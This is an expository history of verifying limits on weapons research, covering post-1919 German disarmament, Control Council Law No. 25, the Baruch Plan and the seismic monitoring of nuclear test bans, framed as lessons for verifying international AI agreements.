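# Verifying limits on research: the arms control record and what it means for AI

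## What it means to verify a limit on research

Arms control agreements usually limit things that one state can count on another's territory, such as missiles, warheads, launchers and troops. A few have also limited the work that leads to weapons. That work has three stages: research finds out what is possible, development builds a working version, and testing tries it out under realistic conditions. Such limits appear in the Allied rules for occupied Germany after 1945, the nuclear test bans, the treaties on biological weapons and missile defence, and the arrangements for Iraq and Iran.

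A limit on research is harder to check than a count of weapons, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not an idea. Under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union could ask each other to open silo roofs so that the inside was visible to satellites. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives this as an example of cooperation between inspector and inspected.

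The Soviet Union met this difficulty in 1985, when it tried to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme of research into defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. Its opening proposal would have banned scientific research on space weapons and all the work that followed from it. A 1986 intelligence paper, the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, admitted how hard it would be to verify a ban on preparing papers inside a laboratory. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was more confident. He told visiting senators that nobody could verify what was in a scientist's brain, but that checking became possible once the work left the laboratory and involved models and military contracts. If satellites could make out car licence plates, he told *Time* magazine, they could certainly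 monitor field tests. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, put the licence-plate claim among the reassurances of "over-enthusiastic arms control polemicists". Even a sharper camera could not have shown what papers were being prepared inside a laboratory. Verification depended on how far a weapon had to develop from an idea towards a finished article before an outsider could see anything.

### From research to deployment

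In the introduction to Sur (1992), *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments*, a United Nations volume, Alan Crawford listed what an observer might detect at each stage of a weapon's life. A long-range ballistic missile, for example, gives off very different traces from one stage to the next.

Research on propellants, heat-resistant materials and guidance comes first, and nearly all of it happens indoors. Crawford's list of possible traces includes laboratory equipment, the professional skills of the staff, electricity consumption, waste, budgets and published papers. An outsider would need access to the building to check most of these, and the state under observation can stop its scientists from publishing. The same research may also serve a civilian space rocket. Crawford noted that, for such reasons, some specialists consider limits on research and development unverifiable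 in practice.

In development, engineers turn the findings into a design and build mock-ups and prototypes. This work leaves more physical evidence than research does, but it can also be done indoors. States also disagree about where development begins. According to the CIA, a Soviet mock-up was the first version of a weapon that the authorities had already approved for full-scale development. American contractors often built mock-ups earlier, before anyone had chosen a design. A treaty that banned work from the first mock-up onward would therefore have stopped the American process at an earlier stage than the Soviet one.

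The missile must then be tested in flight. It takes off from a specialised launch site, crosses the atmosphere and radios telemetry (measurements of its own performance) to the ground. Each of these is an observable signature, a physical trace that an outsider can detect, and a foreign state can pick them up from beyond the border. If the testing state announces the launch in advance, others can have their sensors ready. But Crawford expected a new cruise missile to be much harder to observe in testing than an intercontinental one, and thought a tank might be easier to monitor in production or deployment than in testing.

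Production happens indoors, but observers can look at the raw materials and power going into the factory, the waste coming out, the workforce and the shipments of finished goods. A state that wants to cheat can cut its testing short or hide completed weapons in storage, but it cannot skip production. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union monitored production by stationing people and sensors at the gates of missile factories. Inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to learn which type it held. According to UNIDIR, the two sides set the machine's resolution low enough to avoid revealing sensitive design details.

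Once the missile is deployed, it sits in a silo or on a vehicle, its crews train in the open, and fuelling and maintenance equipment is nearby. A new type of weapon is fairly easy to notice at this stage. Counting the weapons is harder, especially if they are small and mobile, because armed forces have ordinary military reasons to conceal how many they have and where they are.

A large missile's visibility is low in research and development, high in testing, lower again in production and high in deployment. Crawford passed on the suggestion that negotiators should look for the "choke-points" in a weapon's life and concentrate verification there. Testing is the one obvious choke-point for stopping a missile or a nuclear warhead early without sending inspectors into laboratories.

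### The vocabulary of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines it as one country assessing another; UNIDIR's wider definition also covers assessments by international organisations. Sur divides the process into four parts: the obligation being checked; the gathering of information about it; the technical, legal and political analysis of that information; and a finding that the party has or has not complied. Sur does not count the response to a violation as part of verification. The first part deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a vague obligation weakens the other three. If two governments disagree about what "development" means, they will not be able to settle whether the builder of a prototype has broken a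 promise, even with perfect photographs of it.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts, which it uses to watch another state from outside that state's territory. Several American–Soviet treaties forbade interference with them, but negotiators avoided defining them exactly. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the usual American explanation was that the Soviet Union would not explicitly accept the legitimacy of American intelligence posts in third countries, and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded those posts. Any system missing from an incomplete list might also lose the treaty's protection.

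An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where limited activity might occur. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so the host can prepare, while short-notice inspections leave less time to hide things. A challenge inspection follows a specific suspicion, which makes it contentious. UNIDIR judges that the popular ideal of "anytime anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable. Hosts have secrets unrelated to the agreement, and many treaties let them protect these through managed access, which can mean covering equipment with shrouds, switching off certain computers, or admitting inspectors only to selected areas. This compromise is tolerable at a missile base but more awkward in a laboratory, where the notebook or computer file the host wants to shield may be the evidence the inspectors are looking for.

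A declaration is a party's formal statement of its relevant sites and activities, which others can check. It gives inspectors a starting point and analysts figures to compare with their own. A party that is cheating must either declare a prohibited facility or leave it out and hope that nobody finds it. An undeclared room in a university chemistry department is less suspicious than an undeclared missile factory, because it may be an oversight.

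Something is dual-use if it can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. Reactors, rockets and fermenters are all dual-use to some degree, but the problem is more severe in research. A result in basic science may have dozens of applications that its discoverer has not thought of, and the laboratory equipment looks the same whichever application the work eventually serves.

### Missed violations and false accusations

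Anyone judging compliance can make two kinds of error. They can miss a violation, so that the violator gains an advantage while the other parties comply. They can also accuse a party that has complied, which can damage relations, discredit the inspectors and give the accused a reason to leave the agreement.

There is a trade-off between missing violations and raising false alarms. Suppose that inspectors examine 1,000 laboratories, of which 10 are doing prohibited work, and that their methods raise an alarm at 90 per cent of guilty laboratories and 5 per cent of innocent ones. They will find nine violators and miss one. They will also raise the alarm at about 50 innocent laboratories, so about five in six alarms will be false. If the inspectors demand stronger evidence, they might cut the false alarms to 1 per cent of innocent laboratories, or about ten, but they would then miss five violators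 instead of one.

Better evidence, such as a second, independent source of information or a visit to clear up an ambiguity, can reduce both missed violations and false accusations. Neither error disappears, however, as long as some innocent work looks like guilty work, as a good deal of dual-use research does. The only sure way never to miss a violation is to accuse everybody, which guarantees false accusations. Cheating is also rare. UNIDIR observes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, devotes enormous resources to checking all the non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although only a tiny minority might break it. When so few cheat, even a low rate of error among the innocent can produce more false alarms than true ones.

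Governments have therefore accepted verification that falls short of certainty. "Total certainty is unobtainable," wrote Frank Blackaby, then SIPRI's director, in the preface to Krass, and he asked what scale of evasion would matter militarily. UNIDIR's working test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to respond. UNIDIR adds that imperfect verification can still deter violations, because a party that cheats cannot be sure of escaping detection.

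That test works well for missiles. If one side has a thousand, a dozen hidden ones change little, and building enough to matter takes time and space. The test works much less well for research. A small team may produce the result on which a whole programme depends, and once it has, no inspector can take the knowledge back. A violation may therefore matter even if it is too small for inspectors to detect reliably.

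### Activities, events and objects

People often use "limiting research" to mean different things. An agreement may limit an activity, such as research on nerve gas, which goes on for months or years and has no fixed outward appearance. It may limit an event, such as a nuclear explosion, which happens at one place and time. Or it may limit an object, such as a missile or a centrifuge, which inspectors can count. Many agreements limit more than one of these.

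| Agreement | What it limited | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | German tanks, poison gas and other arms, including their manufacture | Objects |
| Allied Control Council Law No. 25, 1946 | Military research in occupied Germany | Activity |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Event |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, producing and keeping biological weapons; the ban does not name research | Activity and objects |
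| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Numbers of interceptors and launchers; development and testing of mobile and space-based defences | All three |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Event |
| SALT II, 1979, and START, 1991 | Numbers of launchers; certain missile flight tests | Objects and events |
| Security Council Resolution 687, 1991 | Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, its longer-range missiles, and work to develop them | Objects and activity |
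| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Event |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and enriched uranium; research on advanced centrifuges and weapon design | Objects and activity |

A limit's purpose can differ from what it forbids. A test ban may aim to stop scientists from designing better warheads, but it forbids only the explosion, so designers can go on calculating without breaking it. Negotiators accept a ban that does less than they wanted because others can check whether it is being followed.

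During the SDI talks, Soviet diplomats moved from proposing a ban on an activity to proposing a ban on objects. In 1985 they asked for a ban on development, "including scientific research". When the Americans raised verification, the Soviets pointed to tests outside the laboratory, which national technical means could observe. By the spring of 1986 they had dropped the reference to scientific research and proposed to ban mock-ups and test models of space-based missile defences, with laboratories open to inspectors who would check that nobody was building any. The CIA thought that the constraint on weapons development had hardly changed, but it is easier for an inspector to look for a model on a workbench than to decide whether a physicist's calculations are directed at a weapon.

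A total ban is generally easier to verify than a partial limit when it covers objects, but less clearly so when it covers research. Inspectors must count missiles if a treaty permits 100 of them, whereas a single sighting proves a violation if the treaty permits none. According to UNIDIR, this reasoning encouraged the INF negotiators to choose a total ban. Some have argued that the same applies to research, because once a weapon is illegal nobody has a reason to study it or to keep such study secret. Crawford raised two objections. States may want to continue research on defences against the banned weapon and keep it secret, as with biological weapons. The same findings may also apply to permitted weapons or commercial products. These objections are strong because they mean that legitimate secret research would remain even under a total ban, and a violator would disguise banned work as research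 of that kind.

Many proposals for limiting artificial intelligence focus on the specialised chips that train AI models, or on the amount of computation in a single training run, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) use as a proxy for risk in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But capability also grows through better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If improved methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a developer who stayed at a fixed cap would, after three years, obtain what had originally required eight times the cap. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which deals only with the use of thousands of chips over several months, notes that inspectors might prove that a model stayed below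 a set number of operations without showing that this limit addressed the original concern. Because a cap on chips alone would not account for better algorithms, an agreement would also have to cover restricted research, meaning AI research that it prohibits or places under monitoring.

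## 1919–1946: research bans on defeated Germany and the first plan for atomic control

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited objects far more than research. It capped the army at 100,000 men and the stocks of guns and ammunition at fixed numbers. Germany could not manufacture or import tanks, armoured cars or poison gas, and it could not have submarines or an air force. A few of the clauses, which Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces in *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), covered earlier stages of weapons work. Article 168 gave Germany three months to close every establishment that made, stored or designed war material without Allied approval. Article 172 required it to disclose how it had made its wartime explosives and toxic chemicals, and Article 177 barred universities from military matters. None of this amounted to a ban on research.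 Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, note that Germany remained free to study chemical warfare.

The named weapons were those of the war that had just ended, and rockets were not among them. The German army began to fund rocket work around 1930, after the inspectors had left, and hired the engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932. The programme eventually produced the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The clause on unapproved design establishments might have covered an army rocket workshop, but an inspector working from the list would have had no reason to look for one.

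### The control commissions

Three Inter-Allied commissions, for the army, the navy and aviation, supervised German disarmament. Their members could go anywhere in German territory as often as they wished, and Germany had to supply documents, labour and money. The naval commission could demand the designs of warships and models of guns. The military commission alone cost 21.8 million gold marks, according to the annotated *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

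That commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, which Burns and Urquidi consider too few. By 1924 its engineers had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them for civilian work. General Francis Bingham, who ran the armaments inspections, admitted that the owners could convert them back in wartime. His staff also had to decide what counted as war material. Much the same machinery made sporting and military rifles, and nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and gunpowder. A British colleague, General Morgan, asked whether an ingot of gun steel was a weapon before anyone had bored it.

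German liaison officers delayed visits or failed to turn up, which gave factory managers an excuse to refuse entry. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections lapsed for most of two years. A general inspection began in September 1924, with almost 800 visits in six weeks. The Allies' preliminary report listed six continuing violations, including a revived General Staff, short-term recruits and unconverted factories, but none concerned the design of new weapons.

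### Development abroad

Much of that design work took place outside Germany, where the commissions had no right of access. In 1922 Krupp, the arms manufacturer, set up a Dutch company and staffed it with its naval designers from Kiel. A 750-ton submarine built in Cadiz became the model for the later U-25 and U-26, and 250-ton boats built in Finland from Dutch drawings were the prototypes for U-1 to U-24. Aircraft firms used branches in Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland. German officials maintained that private work abroad did not breach the treaty, and Burns and Urquidi think they may have been right on a literal reading. Article 179 prohibited military missions to foreign countries, but its wording did not cover company engineers.

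The Soviet Union offered more seclusion. In March 1922 a secret section of the German army signed a preliminary contract with the Junkers company to build aircraft there. An aviation school opened at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, in the mid-1920s. It had trained nearly 100 observers by 1930 and about 120 fighter pilots by 1933. A gas factory near Samara closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were telling them too little. At Kama, a tank school that opened near Kazan in 1929, German crews and engineers tested prototypes that Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall had built with army money. *Sowing the Wind*, published in War on the Rocks, counts four secret German bases in all.

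The outlines of the arrangement leaked to the European press at the time, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origins of World War II* (2022). The *Manchester Guardian* published details in early December 1926, and on 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the cooperation in the German parliament. The Allies had announced a few days earlier that they would withdraw the last commission, and they went ahead on 31 January 1927. Lipetsk and Kama stayed open until 1933.

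Historians disagree about how much the inspectors missed. Burns and Urquidi conclude that no significant evasion escaped them, though they concede that treaty violators may not leave documents for historians to find. As evidence that Germany gained little from its efforts, they note that its army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft in 1931, and ammunition for only 14 days of war with Poland in 1933. The historian Ian Johnson, who drew on 23 archives in five countries, takes close to the opposite view in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance*. He argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without the secret work, and that almost every tank it had at the start of the war derived from engineering done in the Soviet Union.

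Johnson's claim about the war is hard to prove, because German firms were developing weapons in several other countries too. Rearmament also remained slow after Hitler took power. His order of late 1933 to triple the army took 18 months to carry out because the army lacked equipment. But Johnson's measure is better for judging a limit on development, because ten tanks show how weak Germany was in 1931, but not how soon it could build more. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another hundred the following year. Germany's first submarines left the shipyards in 1935, built to designs that its engineers had already tried abroad.

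After 1927 the Allies relied on attachés, spies and careful reading of documents. The German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a section called "Generalstab", the General Staff that the treaty had abolished. A trade catalogue advertised military aircraft. At manoeuvres a British attaché noticed that the German army's dummy anti-tank guns had wooden barrels but steel carriages and working sights, so a unit that had hidden real barrels could arm itself in a few hours. Burns and Urquidi judge these sources as reliable as the commissions had been. They were much less useful as public evidence. When France assembled a dossier on German rearmament in 1933, the British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but the foreign secretary, John Simon, refused to take the case to the League of Nations. He wanted to protect disarmament talks in Geneva, and he said Britain could not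 offer secret intelligence as proof.

### Control Council Law No. 25

In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and took over its government, so they could regulate laboratories directly. On 29 April 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet commanders signed Control Council Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*. Its aims were to prohibit research for military purposes, control research that might create a "war potential", and direct the rest towards peaceful ends.

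The rules depended on the subject of the research, with sensitive subjects listed in Schedules A and B, and on how close the work was to use. The Control Council defined "fundamental" research as exploration in search of new knowledge, principles, compounds or materials. "Applied" research included turning such findings into a pilot plant, improving an industrial process, and holding field trials of new devices, so it covered most of what other agreements call development and testing.

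| Type of work | Rule under Law No. 25 |
|---|---|
| Applied research of a wholly or primarily military nature, or on a Schedule A subject | Prohibited |
| Applied research on a Schedule B subject | Prohibited without the Zone Commander's written permission |
| Applied research on other subjects | Allowed after written notice |
| Fundamental research on a Schedule A subject | Allowed after written notice |

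Schedule A began with applied nuclear physics and applied aerodynamics, and also covered rocket propulsion, gas turbines and the remote control of aircraft, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Applied Science Restricted in Germany* (1946). The Allies had thus closed the gap that Versailles left. But even this law allowed fundamental nuclear physics, provided the physicist first sent the Zone Commander a description of the proposed work and its "potentialities". The line between fundamental and applied research was also unclear in some cases. A chemist who discovered a new poison, for example, could claim to have been looking for new compounds, which was fundamental research.

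The Control Council required every research establishment to report each year on all its work, in language as non-technical as possible. The Zone Commander could also demand a complete inventory of equipment and a full set of accounts. These rules applied to any university, institute or company with a research unit. The person in charge was responsible for compliance, and penalties ranged from prison to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death. A court could also dissolve the establishment and confiscate its property. The Control Council ordered the removal of senior scientists who had been more than nominally active in Nazi organisations, but past work on weapons was not in itself a ground for dismissal.

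This licensing system made scientists responsible for disclosing their research. An inspector who found an unreported project did not have to prove a military purpose, because failing to report the project was already an offence. The paperwork was also useful to intelligence agencies. The CIA's *Research Establishments* listed a complete set of the applications and reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948 as available on loan from the agency's library.

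It is difficult to say how well Law No. 25 worked. The files record what laboratories chose to disclose, and the law alone cannot explain why Germany did not rearm in those years. The Allies had also removed equipment and taken many of the leading weapons specialists to their own countries. Germany had little money for a secret programme, and there were foreign troops in every city.

The Allies lifted their controls in stages. When they handed most powers to the new West German state in 1949, they kept authority over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research", and the right to request and verify information (Federal Register, 1949). The remaining controls ended with the occupation of West Germany in 1955.

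### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Six weeks before the commanders signed Law No. 25, five consultants to the US State Department proposed a way to control atomic energy in countries that had not been defeated. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and their leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

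The group had begun by looking for an inspection system that would make a ban on atomic weapons safe. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as nations ran their own atomic energy programmes. A power programme and a bomb programme share many steps, including mining uranium and producing material that can fuel a reactor or a weapon. If governments could lawfully take these steps, inspectors would have to detect small diversions from a large flow of material or work out what the operator intended. Every government would also suspect its rivals of moving towards a bomb and want to keep up. The consultants thought this rivalry was the reason inspection could not work as the only means of control.

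They also foresaw a staffing problem. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they inspected, in a science that was changing quickly. Good physicists would not stay long in a job checking other people's work, and those who stayed would fall behind.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous activities away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, search for new deposits and study ways of recovering the metals from poor ores. It would also run the plants that produced bomb material, while nations used small reactors and radioactive isotopes under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be in violation, and inspectors could look for the mine without having to establish what the ore was for.

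The authority would also do leading research, including research on atomic explosives, which no nation would be allowed to do itself. Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as physics advanced. If somebody found a cheaper way to separate uranium, or a new material that would explode, the authority's staff needed to know first. Otherwise its inspectors would be searching for plants that a violator no longer needed. Interesting research would also attract scientists whom a police force could not recruit.

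The plan would not have revealed a secret calculation in a national laboratory, but it made such a calculation less dangerous by denying the laboratory the uranium for a bomb. It also carried risks, since the authority would be training an international staff in bomb design, and a government could seize the plants on its territory. The consultants proposed spreading the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized its plants, the others would be warned and the aggressor would not gain a decisive lead.

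### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice for the task, presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and its leading role in research, but added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned that the transition would take considerable time.

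Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the details of control later. The American sequence would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet one would have disarmed the United States before anybody could check what Soviet physicists were doing. On 30 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the plan in the Security Council, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

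The two governments had disagreed over the order of steps, sovereignty and punishment. The claim that an authority leading the field in research would be better at recognising evasion remains plausible but untested.

### Control without occupation

Between 1919 and 1946, only an occupying power controlled research directly. No negotiated treaty would let a foreign general license a university's experiments or have the head of an institute put on trial. Defeat without full occupation did not give the victors this control. The Versailles inspectors could go anywhere in Germany, but the German army, ministries and companies kept evading them. The inspections the Security Council imposed on Iraq after 1991 also followed a defeat without full occupation.

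Some provisions of Law No. 25 could work without an occupier. Governments could agree to register laboratories, list equipment and give notice of certain experiments, and enforce these duties through their own courts. But a government that wanted the prohibited work done would be policing itself. General von Seeckt, who commanded the German army in the early 1920s, wrote that the government must have no official knowledge of the dealings with Moscow, but leading members of each cabinet knew about them in general terms and some helped.

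In 1954, as part of the agreements that ended the occupation and restored its sovereignty, West Germany promised its new allies not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise did not cover research.

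## 1954–1963: why the first nuclear test ban left out underground tests

In March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killed one of the crew and made several others seriously ill. The campaign for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout, but a ban could also slow weapons development.

Weapons designers relied on test explosions. They wanted to make hydrogen bombs lighter and to shrink the trigger, the fission bomb that sets off the fusion fuel. They could calculate how a new design should behave, but no laboratory in the 1950s could reproduce the conditions inside an exploding bomb, so they had to test the design by exploding it. Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". *Seismological Methods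 for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996) quotes him in its history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT).

Weapons research continued even when testing stopped. The nuclear powers stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe then concluded that Soviet designers had made sizeable gains in yield, weight and trigger size, and had done much of the preliminary research during the pause.

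Foreign states could detect a test in the open air fairly easily. On 19 September 1957, the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, deep enough under the Nevada desert to contain all the radioactive products. The testers wanted to avoid fallout, which had forced them to wait up to three weeks for a favourable wind. But a contained explosion left no debris for foreign aircraft to collect, so other states could detect it only by its seismic waves.

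The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected the Rainier test. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. That recording contained many signals of about the same size within 24 hours and did not show which, if any, came from Nevada.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

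The fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior as pulses of compression, as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when a P-wave arrives, seismologists can work out where it started and how deep. This rules out a nuclear test in most cases, because nobody can bury a bomb 60 km down, and an explosion at sea would send a loud sound through the water. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that location and depth alone were enough to identify over 90 per cent of Soviet seismic events as earthquakes.

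For the rest, scientists in 1958 accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But the P-wave often emerged so gradually from the background noise that nobody could tell which way the ground first moved. A dishonest station operator could also reverse the reading by switching a few wires.

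A much better method appeared only in the 1960s. It compares body waves, such as P-waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Explosions produce weak surface waves for their size. In 1963 the seismologist James Brune and his colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. They found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions with similar short-period waves. The method eventually let seismologists identify practically all the shallow events that location and depth had left in doubt, down to a body-wave magnitude (mb) of about 4.5. Richards and Zavales judge that it came too late to influence the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

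### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected at first that a ban was a political matter, but the Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. The delegates soon agreed that sound waves, radio waves and debris would reveal tests in the atmosphere, and underwater sound would reveal tests in the ocean. But they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

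The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

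The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The two sides could not agree on who would send the inspectors. The Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto. The conference also left out deliberate evasion, and Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, immediately attacked the omission.

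### The data from Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before the pause in testing, the United States carried out a series of explosions in Nevada called Hardtack II. In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that, based on the new data, Penney's network would reliably identify only events above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell apart from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists understood by the early 1970s that the true figure for those two countries was approximately zero.

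Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above worldwide, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated the network, expecting it to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, rather than 3 or 3.5. Only two of the eight underground explosions in Hardtack II had produced enough seismic data for him to use.

The Soviet delegates first refused to consider the data because the seismometers differed from those the experts had specified. This objection was weak, but they later made a better one. The structure of the Earth's upper mantle spreads out and weakens seismic waves in a "shadow zone" between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from an explosion. The Americans included readings from this zone in their averages, which made the explosions look smaller. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, underestimating the explosions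 also increased the number of earthquakes that seemed to match a given yield.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude with the relation

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a wave ten times larger adds one unit. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. Both depend on the rock around the bomb and on how much of the wave's energy the Earth absorbs on the way to the stations.

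*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives constants for the main American and Soviet test sites. The table compares them with the relation that Romney apparently used.

| Relation | a | b | mb of a 5-kiloton explosion | Yield at mb 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, around 1960 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 4.37 | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, from later data | 3.92 | 0.81 | 4.49 | about 10 kilotons |
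| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, from later data | 4.45 | 0.75 | 4.97 | about 2.5 kilotons |

The last column mattered because in February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Its experts believed this magnitude corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. At Semipalatinsk, which became the main Soviet test site, the limit would have been 2.5 kilotons. The treaty would therefore have restricted Soviet designers much more than American ones, though neither government knew it. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests.

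There was already a hint that the relation varied from place to place. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves matched those of a five-kiloton explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, refused to accept this because the Soviet side had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the report understandable given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

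American scientists saw the effect in December 1961, when Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton explosion had in Nevada. But the seismologists misjudged Gnome's position and estimated its depth at 130 km, when it was about 350 metres. Under the Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules, an event at 130 km would have counted as an earthquake, and nobody could have inspected it.

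### Muffling an explosion

In early 1959 Latter found a way to hide an underground test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts its surroundings, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the same bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back into place, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Bethe recalled that when he and Latter presented the theory in Geneva, the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They conceded that it was valid but doubted that anyone could make it work.

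The best measurement came after the negotiations. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Sterling's low-frequency waves were about 70 times smaller than those of a tightly packed explosion of the same yield. Since log₁₀ 70 is about 1.85, full decoupling lowers the magnitude by 1.85 units. For five kilotons, with the constants for Semipalatinsk:

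- packed tightly in rock: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 5 = 4.97
- in a large cavity: mb = 4.97 − 1.85 = 3.12

A common shortcut divides the yield by 70 instead, reducing it to 0.07 kilotons, which gives a magnitude of 3.59. This makes the muffled test look easier to detect than it is, because the factor of 70 applies to the size of the waves, not the yield. The lower magnitude agrees better with the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which derives magnitudes of 2.4 and 3.4 for fully decoupled explosions of one and ten kilotons in salt at Azgir, Kazakhstan.

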